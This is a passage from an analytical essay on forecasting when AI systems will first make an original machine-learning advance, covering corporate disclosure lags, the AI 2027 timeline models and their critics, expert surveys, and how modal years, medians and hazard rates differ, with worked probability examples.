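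### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind has stated that the Gemini models it assessed did not reach the research-automation thresholds in its safety framework. This is useful evidence that higher milestones, such as a Superhuman AI Researcher, have not been reached. It is little help in determining whether the first advance has occurred, because a company's AI systems can make individual discoveries while remaining below such thresholds. For example, Google DeepMind has credited AlphaEvolve with shortening Gemini's training by 1%, which is far short of automating its researchers' work.

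### Whether companies will keep their best models private

Most of these sources would become less informative if companies stopped releasing the models that do their research. Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about this possibility in interviews in 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and most of the others were academics. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

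Participants were more divided on what AI companies would do with a model capable of research. Of the 20 who addressed this clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances. Meta, for example, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten participants cited scarce computing power, since a chip that serves customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Participant 10 argued that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries, in which case a company would earn more by keeping the model for its own research than by selling access. Six participants mentioned security, including the risk that other developers would copy the model's abilities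 by training on its answers.

The main argument for expecting companies to release their best models was also financial. Ten participants thought companies would have to because they depend on revenue and investors. Participant 23, a startup founder, said that companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show growing sales to do it. Seven participants expected governments to intervene against secrecy, and one of them imagined an FBI raid. Participants also expected employees to leak milestones and companies to boast about them.

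Both sets of arguments can be right, because a company can keep a model for itself and sell a weaker version of it. Participant 18 expected companies to train a large model, hold it back, and use it to teach smaller and cheaper models for customers. Outsiders would then see regular releases but have little idea how far those releases were behind the internal models.

The study is better evidence about the reasons than about the percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, many of whom they had found through papers on self-improving AI or through other participants. People who worry about secret AI research may have been more willing to talk about it. The interviews also predate the agents of 2026.

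Companies have a stronger commercial reason to keep machine-learning results secret than to keep models secret. A company has to sell access to some model, but it can build a better training method into its products without telling anyone how the method works. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions. Publishing a mathematical proof from an internal model, by contrast, brings the developer publicity and gives competitors little help in building models. OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers is therefore weak evidence that it would publish a machine-learning advance as readily.

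### What companies have to disclose

Neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act nor the European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose discoveries made by their internal models, such as a new training method. The California act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to make them public. The EU act's duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the market.

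Much of what outsiders know comes from voluntary disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for voluntarily revealing a good deal in August, some of it alarming, on the presumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. OpenAI has argued that it and other companies should be required to track their progress toward recursive self-improvement publicly. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena the unredacted METR assessment, and Mowshowitz agreed.

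In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend figures that companies could start collecting, including how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of salaries, how many researchers each company employs, and how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions. Companies could report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

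Such figures would be much better than lines of code, but they would only measure the amount of automation and its effects. An outsider trying to date the first advance would need a record of who proposed each important new method, who chose it for testing, and when. Companies' agent logs probably contain much of this already. Requiring companies to preserve the logs for methods that go into a major training run would cost little and make it far easier to confirm an advance later.

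### Correcting a forecast for late disclosure

A forecaster who has estimated when the advance will happen inside a company can forecast when the public will learn of it by adding an estimate of the disclosure lag. This lag is the time between the advance and the day outsiders can know of it.

Suppose the internal event has a 40% chance of happening in year 1, 30% in year 2 and 15% in year 3. The remaining 15% covers later years and "never". Suppose also that the company has a 50% chance of disclosing an advance in the same year and a 30% chance of disclosing it a year later, and otherwise discloses nothing within the three years.

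The public can learn of an advance in year 2 in two ways. The advance may happen in year 2 and come out at once, or it may have happened in year 1 and come out late:

(30% × 0.5) + (40% × 0.3) = 15% + 12% = 27%.

The same method gives the other years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the internal event | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Event that year, immediate disclosure | 20% | 15% | 7.5% |
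| Event the year before, late disclosure | 0% | 12% | 9% |
| Chance of the public event | 20% | 27% | 16.5% |
| Internal event by the end of the year | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Public event by the end of the year | 20% | 47% | 63.5% |

The modal year moves from year 1 to year 2, and the median moves from year 2, when the chance of the internal event passes 50%, to year 3. Both move by a year even though half of all advances in this example come out immediately.

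By the end of year 3, the two totals differ by 21.5 percentage points. Advances that the company never discloses in the period account for 17 of those points, and year 3 advances that it discloses in year 4 account for the other 4.5.

The result is sensitive to the disclosure probabilities, which nobody has measured for machine-learning advances. If the chance of immediate disclosure were 30% instead of 50%, with the chance of a one-year delay unchanged, the probabilities of the public event in years 1, 2 and 3 would be 12%, 21% and 13.5%. These add up to 46.5%, so the median would fall after year 3.

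The calculation also assumes that every advance is equally likely to become public. A company has more reason to hide a method that halves its training costs than one that saves 1%, so the first advance the public hears about may be less important than the first one that happened. A forecaster can account for this by using separate disclosure probabilities for large and small advances.

A forecaster can use the same numbers to work out how much to infer from silence. Suppose year 2 ends without an announcement. The forecaster had given a 70% chance that the advance would have happened by then, and a 47% chance that it would have happened and become public, which leaves a 23% chance that it happened but is still secret. The chance of no announcement was 53%, so the probability that the advance has already happened is now 23 ÷ 53, or about 43%.

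After a third year with no announcement, a forecaster with these beliefs should put the probability that the advance has already happened at 21.5 ÷ 36.5, or about 59%.

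## Forming the probability distribution

No public forecast is for the first advance itself. Forecasters have published dates for fully automated coding, for AI systems that replace human researchers, and for AI that can do nearly any desk job. These dates come from extrapolated trends, surveys and individual judgment. Anyone who wants a distribution for the first advance has to start from these milestones and adjust.

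### Extending the trend in task length

*AI 2027* came with a forecast by Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and forecasters at FutureSearch. They estimated when the leading AGI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does coding tasks far faster than the company's best engineer. They used two methods, time-horizon extension and benchmarks-and-gaps.

Time-horizon extension extrapolates a trend that METR had measured. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. The AI Futures Project estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

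The forecasters then estimated how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years on METR's test tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. They also had to decide whether the horizon would double faster over time. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take equally long, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

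The table gives the time from March 2025 to the required horizon under each assumption. It uses 2,000 working hours per year and excludes the forecast's other adjustments.

| Doubling time | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Shrinks by 10% each time | 29 months | 37 months |
| Grows by 10% each time | 71 months | 168 months |

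When the doubling time shrinks, the periods form a series whose sum is finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

Under this assumption the horizon passes every length, including 1,200 years, within 45 months. The large disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland about the required horizon then changes the date by only eight months, compared with more than two years if the doubling time stays constant.

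The full forecast also added time for making the system fast and cheap enough, and accounted for AI's help with AI research along the way and, with a small correction, for internal models being ahead of public ones. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039 and Jurkovic's from 2025 to 2033.

### Starting from a benchmark and adding the gaps

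The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, such as making training code run faster. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human attempts would score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

A system that scores 1.5 on RE-Bench could still be far from doing an engineer's job, so the forecasters listed what it might lack. They then estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap.

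| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

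The simulation then shortened these periods to allow for AI speeding up the work. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. FutureSearch's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

Working without ready-made tests is the gap that matters most for a first advance, because no one can prepare a test for an idea before someone has had it. The forecasters also disagreed a great deal about this gap, with FutureSearch's estimate six times Jurkovic's.

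In December 2025, the group disclosed an error in the code for this method. The code was supposed to raise the speed-up from AI gradually. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the speed-up halfway through should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error made the median about nine months too early.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

The pseudonymous critic titotal objected that almost nothing in the model had been checked against data. titotal mainly criticized the assumption that doublings speed up, arguing that no measurements supported it and that the curve was arbitrary. titotal also complained that the forecasters had replaced the fitted RE-Bench curve with their own guesses about when the benchmark would saturate, and that the model was too complicated for the evidence behind it.

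Lifland, replying also for Kokotajlo, conceded several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But Lifland defended the approach, arguing that it was reasonable to adjust a quantitative model by intuition, and that checking more of the model against data was not yet feasible without leaving out highly relevant factors. By then Lifland had revised both methods, and the medians had moved to 2029 and 2030. The revised versions still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Without built-in acceleration of the doublings, the chance fell but stayed above 10%.

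titotal was right about what kind of evidence the forecast provides. The choice of a 10% reduction per doubling, which nobody measured, can move the date by three years. But a constant doubling time would be a guess too, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue unchanged. The reasonable response is to treat the output as organized judgment, run the model under several assumptions, and report how far the date moves. The group later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

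The measured part of the trend has also changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about 3.3-fold a year under METR's original estimate. It predicts that growth will slow again once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly, so the faster rate does not settle the argument about acceleration.

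*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's next model, gave a much later median of 2032 for the superhuman coder. There was little new evidence, and the date moved mostly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's help with AI research. For an Automated Coder (AC), the model gave a median of late 2030 with Lifland's settings. Lifland then moved the median by hand to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. The final distribution gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

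By August 2026 the group was looking for alternatives to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They tracked uplift minus 1, so that no speedup counts as zero. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, this value is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, and engineers are five times as fast. Uplift is closer to real work than a test score is, but companies' estimates of it often rest on what their staff report.

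### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts within days. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They therefore tried several simpler methods and compared the dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

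| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago |
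| Tom Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

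The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is the most persuasive row because it gives 2027 even on the assumption that AI will not accelerate research any further. The full model's February date deserves less weight. It comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's estimate, an outcome that was very unlikely under the model. The date moved later when the authors also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also published quickly and warned that the calculations might contain errors.

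Six rows are not six independent pieces of evidence, since several of them start from METR's estimate and much of the data comes from one company. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI would be

1 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 1.24,

and the group would have had much less reason to revise its forecast. At the top of METR's range, a factor of 3, the same calculation gives 2.6.

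Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions and also lists many skeptics. Christiano, who had bet against an early Olympiad gold medal, now expected very rapid progress very soon, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. These revisions followed the same METR report, so a forecaster who has already taken that report into account should not count each of them as further evidence.

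Kwa reduced the group's model to eight parameters, and METR published this simpler version in February. It gives a later date, about 2032. The simplification addresses titotal's complaint about complexity, but the inputs are still difficult to choose.

### Asking thousands of researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, it received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it invited. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

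Respondents estimated when AI could do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, even if none chose to. Three of the tasks were part of machine-learning research, and a separate question covered the researcher's whole job.

| Milestone | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | Improve an existing open model on a chosen benchmark, given a one-sentence instruction |
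| Replicate a paper | Repeat a published machine-learning study to a recognized standard |
| Write a paper | Answer a one-sentence research question with a study good enough for a leading conference |
| Automate the occupation "AI researcher" | Do the job better and more cheaply than people |

Writing a paper comes closest to a first advance, since a person supplies only a short question and the AI system does everything else. The two differ because a laboratory might never build such a system even if it could, and because a conference may accept a sound study that gives the field no new method. Automating the whole occupation is closer to SAR.

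The combined forecast gave fine-tuning at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028. Only six tasks, including replicating a paper and writing one, were more than ten years from reaching a 50% chance. Respondents expected AI researchers to be automated even later, after truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons.

Grace and colleagues collected three year-probability pairs from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

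The two versions of the question are logically equivalent, but respondents given fixed years made systematically later forecasts. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents given fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years, compared with 34 years for those given fixed years. The same effect had appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

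This may happen because people take the years in a question as a hint about the right scale. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that anything under 10 is extreme. Forecasters who name 2028 as the median for the first advance can check themselves for the effect by asking, a week later, how likely the event is by the end of 2028. If 30% feels right, the two answers conflict, and they have to work out which one to change.

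Wording mattered even more in another pair of questions. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task by 2047, but did not put the same chance on machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues warn that results this sensitive to wording are not an accurate guide to the date.

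The survey's dates for research already look too late. Respondents expected AI to produce publishable mathematical theorems about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. Three years after the survey, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by a single model. The AI Scientist produced a workshop paper within two years of the survey. That paper fell short of the conference standard in the survey's question, but respondents had thought the full task was more than a decade away.

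### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026. The institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, so it can see how their views change and eventually which of them were right.

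One question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

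The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. This happens between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years.

This kind of AGI is much harder to achieve than a first advance, because one system has to beat strong professionals in every office occupation. A person could expect a first advance in 2027 and this AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

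The panel has also tended to underestimate progress. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

An earlier round, in November and December 2025, was about AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts of coding scores, junior hiring, company values and data center growth. The median expert thought the best score on a hard programming benchmark would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The problem set was small, so a few correct answers could change the score a lot, but the institute had found the same tendency to underestimate progress on three other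 benchmarks. It seems reasonable to move the panel's dates for technical milestones somewhat earlier, though errors about test scores are weaker evidence about whether AI can replace whole occupations.

### Clark's judgment

In issue 455 of the newsletter *Import AI*, published in May 2026, Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark's milestone is a system that could plausibly build its own successor. Clark did not expect this in 2026, but thought somebody might demonstrate it within a year or two with a model smaller than the best ones.

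Clark looked at many benchmarks, acknowledged that each had flaws, and based the estimate on the direction they shared rather than on a formula.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, 2026 |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
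| Speeding up the training of a small model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

For comparison, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the small model's training four times as fast. Clark added that agents had begun to manage other agents, and that companies with very large budgets had made automated AI research an explicit goal. AI systems were still well behind people at post-training, where the best scored 25–28% on a benchmark on which models tuned by people at AI companies scored 51%.

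Clark's evidence is much stronger for engineering than for original ideas. A computer can score every test in the table. Clark offered little evidence of invention outside mathematics, where a Gemini model had tried about 700 open problems and produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians involved found interesting. Clark also noted that no more impressive machine insight had appeared in the ten years since a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. OpenAI's mathematics results have since weakened that objection.

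Reaching Clark's milestone would not guarantee the first advance. Clark thinks engineering alone might be enough, so a system could reach the milestone without having an idea that METR would grade "deep". But a system that ran whole research programs would make so many attempts that it would probably find at least one new method or one exceptionally large gain. A forecaster who shares Clark's view should therefore give the first advance a chance of around 60% or more by the end of 2028, but cannot treat 60% as a strict minimum.

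### Any developer, or one in particular

Many of these estimates are about a single company. The AI Futures Project forecasts what the leading company will build, and METR's evidence comes from Anthropic. But the first advance can come from any developer, so it should arrive earlier than the first one at a company chosen beforehand.

Suppose five developers each have a 15% chance of making a first advance in a given year, and that their chances are independent. The probability that all five fail is 0.85 multiplied by itself five times, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

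1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.44 = 56%.

One developer with a 15% chance every year would not pass 50% until its fifth year. Five independent developers pass it in the first.

If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the five developers all succeed in the same year or all fail, and the combined chance stays at 15%. The actual correlation lies between these extremes. In the table, each developer's average chance stays at 15% and only the correlation varies.

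| Link between the developers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Half of all years are good, with a 25% chance each, and half are bad, with a 5% chance each | 49% |
| One year in five is very good, with a 75% chance each, and success is impossible in the others | 20% |
| Perfect | 15% |

There are reasons to expect AI companies' chances of success to be fairly strongly linked. The companies use similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, nearly all the models came up with the same ideas. If current methods cannot produce original ideas, that limit probably applies to everyone. But once models are good enough, success depends more on individual companies' choices, such as whether they give their agents a broad question and enough computing power. Researchers outside the large companies can also try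 with released models, which adds many more chances.

### From these milestones to the first advance

A forecast for SAR can serve as a floor for the first advance. Take a forecaster who reads Lifland and colleagues' "likely" as a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development. The forecaster also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule SAR out, which reduces the figure to 48%. The forecaster gives this view a weight of 40%, and gives the other 60% to a slower view in which SAR has only a 5% chance:

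(0.4 × 48%) + (0.6 × 5%) ≈ 22%.

The first advance should then have at least a 22% chance by the end of 2027. It could also happen without SAR. If the forecaster gives that a 30% chance in the remaining 78% of cases, the total rises by about 23 percentage points to about 46%. These inputs are only illustrative, but half of the total comes from the 30% estimate. No published model or survey provides that estimate, so the forecaster has to base it on evidence about original work, such as InnovationEval, the speedrun experiments and METR's "signs of life".

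Hazard rates help to spread a total probability over several years. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For example, it might be 20% in year 1, 35% in year 2 and 50% in each of the next two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 20% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the event happens in that year | 20% | 28% | 26% | 13% |
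| Chance that it has happened by the end of the year | 20% | 48% | 74% | 87% |

The 28% for year 2 is the 80% chance that the event did not happen in year 1, multiplied by the 35% hazard rate for year 2. Year 2 is the most likely year even though the hazard rate is higher in years 3 and 4, because the event has often already happened by then.

The shape of the hazard rate depends on what is holding back the advance. If AI systems are steadily getting better at original research, the rate should rise each year. During the argument over titotal's criticism, one reader argued instead that AI research still lacks some theoretical insight, and that nobody can predict from trends when someone will find it. On that view, the hazard rate is constant and the most likely single year is always the next one. The improvement in experimental skill from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 favors a rising rate, but Prime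 Intellect's failure to find any fundamentally new method in 153 runs is a reason not to make it rise too steeply.

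## Stating the forecast: modal year, median and the rest of the distribution

Most forecasters give only the modal year or the median date, because a distribution over many years does not fit in a headline. The two can be years apart in the same forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives the first advance these chances.

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of the year |
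|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 32% |
| 3 | 16% | 48% |
| 4 | 12% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 68% |
| Later or never | 32% | |

The modal year is year 2, but the forecaster gives the advance only a 22% chance of happening in that year and a 32% chance of happening by the end of it. The forecaster therefore thinks the odds are about two to one that the advance will not have happened by then.

The median falls early in year 4. The cumulative probability is 48% at the end of year 3, and year 4 adds 12 points, so it reaches 50% about two months into year 4 if those points are spread evenly over the year.

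Someone who mistakes "year 2" for the median will think the forecaster gives at least a 50% chance of the advance happening by the end of that year, when the forecaster gives 32%.

### Why the mode usually comes first

An advance that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than today, but it could take decades. Forecasts of this kind therefore tend to have a long tail of late dates. The lognormal distribution is a common way to describe that shape. A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, with its center at μ and a spread of σ. Three summaries of it are:

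- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

A lognormal forecast with a median of 3 years and σ = 0.8 (σ² = 0.64) has a mode of 3 × exp(−0.64) ≈ 1.6 years and a mean of 3 × exp(0.32) ≈ 4.1 years. A forecaster with this distribution could truthfully give any of these three figures when asked when the advance will come.

The next table keeps the median at 3 years and changes only the uncertainty.

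| σ | Mode (years) | Mean (years) | Chance that the event has happened by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 12% |

When a forecaster becomes less sure of the date but keeps the same median, the mode moves earlier, so anyone following only the mode will conclude that the forecaster now expects the advance sooner. The mean moves later because it is sensitive to very late dates. Forecasters should avoid the mean because it has no finite value if there is any chance that the advance never happens.

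### A modal year that is always next year

The mode is least informative when the hazard rate is constant. Suppose it is 10% every year. The chance that the advance happens in year 1 is then 10%, in year 2 it is 0.9 × 10% = 9%, in year 3 it is 8.1%, and it keeps falling. The modal year is therefore the first one, but the median is the time t at which

0.9ᵗ = 0.5, so t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years.

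At the start of 2027, this forecaster's modal year is 2027. If the advance still hasn't happened a year later, the modal year becomes 2028, and the year after that it becomes 2029. The median also moves back by a year each time, but it stays more than six years away, so it never makes the advance look imminent. There is a 59% chance that the forecaster's first five modal years will all be wrong, without the forecaster having made any mistake.

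The mode also depends on how finely the forecaster divides time. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example switches to half-years. Year 2's 22% splits evenly, with 11% in each half, but 13 of year 3's 16 percentage points go into its first half, because a company plans to open a huge data center then. The most likely half-year is now the first half of year 3. The probability of each whole year is unchanged, and the median stays early in year 4.

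Wide bins can be just as misleading. In the first table, "later or never" has a higher probability than any single year, so a survey offering those six options would record it as this forecaster's most likely answer. When the periods double in length, the lognormal example gives a 22% chance of the advance coming one to two years from now, 33% for two to four years and 25% for four to eight. The most likely period contains the median, but the most likely single year is still year 2.

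### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median for AGI in January 2024, when the team started its first draft, according to the AI Futures Project. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but the team kept the scenario set in 2027.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post published at the launch, co-author Scott Alexander gave two reasons for keeping the scenario's year as 2027. It was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and it "would be annoying to change". Lifland likewise said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. The team also didn't think a year's difference would change the scenario's implications much.

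Calling 2027 the mode may sound like an excuse, but the arithmetic supports it. If each median is read as the middle of its year, Kokotajlo's was 3.25 years away in April 2025 and Lifland's was 6.25. Suppose both distributions were lognormal, with σ = 0.6 for Kokotajlo and σ = 1 for Lifland. The modes would be

3.25 × exp(−0.36) ≈ 2.3 years and 6.25 × exp(−1) ≈ 2.3 years,

which both fall in the summer of 2027. These values of σ are only illustrative. Still, they show that two people whose medians are three years apart can sincerely agree on the most likely year. Crowd forecasts of AGI on Metaculus and Manifold had a similar shape that spring, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

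Alexander also suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning about a 20% chance that events would move at least that quickly. A scenario can be both modal and unusually fast. In the lognormal example with σ = 0.8, the event has only a 21% chance of happening by the mode.

Few of these details reached newspaper readers. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" the forecast. It gave the early 2030s, instead of 2027, as the date for AI that codes autonomously, and 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario was published. But it gave no earlier median,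 so readers could not work out how much the forecast had actually changed. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027 in the scenario, which makes the apparent delay more than six years, whereas Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

In its correction that month, the AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame for the newspapers' confusion. It called their comparison "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also changed the default display on its website from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's.

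The correction distinguishes a third statistic, which is easy to mistake for a median: the date a model produces when every input is set to its median value. Suppose an advance requires two steps, one after the other. Each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five, independently of the other. The median for each step is one year, so a model run at median settings gives two years. The possible totals are:

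| Total time | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| 6 years | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% |
| 10 years | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

The true median is six years, three times the model's output. Six years is also the most likely total, even though each step is most likely to take one year.

Scenario writers can make the same mistake if they choose the most likely next event at every point. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the more likely option will leave such events out, but over two years the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* had probably included too few surprises. Leaving them out affects forecast dates most when the surprises, such as wars, regulation and chip shortages, are more likely to cause delays than to speed up progress.

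Critics of the title argued that many people would remember only the title, and that the authors would seem to be changing their prediction after the fact whenever they gave a later date. One critic proposed renaming the scenario to make clear that 2027 was a supposition. The team was reluctant, since a footnote had stated from the start that the team's medians were later. At one point the team planned to add a second scenario, set around 2032, to represent Lifland's median.

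Lifland later acknowledged that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed that 2027 was not its median. But Lifland also thought many readers had rightly come to see fast progress as possible.

The critics were right about the title, because more people see the year in a title than read a footnote. It was reasonable to keep the draft's story set in 2027, but naming the whole work after that year turned a detail of the story into its best-known claim. The explanatory note that Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the foreword in November 2025 would have prevented much of the confusion if it had been there in April.

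### When a modal year is useful

A modal year is a sensible choice for a detailed scenario. A story about how governments and companies respond to an advance has to be set in a particular year, because the available chips, the people in office and the state of competition all depend on the date. If the writer can tell only one story, the modal year is the year most likely to be right. A team running an exercise for officials could choose it for the same reason.

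Neither the modal year nor the median is a good choice for a deadline. Suppose a regulator needs a review panel in place before the first advance. With the chances in the worked example, a panel that is ready by the start of year 2, the modal year, will be too late in 10% of cases, and one that is ready by the median will be too late in half of them. The regulator should therefore decide how much risk of being late is acceptable and read the date from the early part of the distribution. The modal year gives a tolerable deadline in this example, but under the constant 10% hazard rate the modal year is year 1, so the panel would have to be ready immediately.

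The best single guess depends on how errors are penalized. If only the exact year counts, the forecaster should name the mode. If the penalty grows with the number of years by which the guess misses, the median is better. In the worked example, if we count "later or never" as year 10, naming the mode (year 2) gives an average error of 3.3 years, while naming the median (year 4) gives 2.9.

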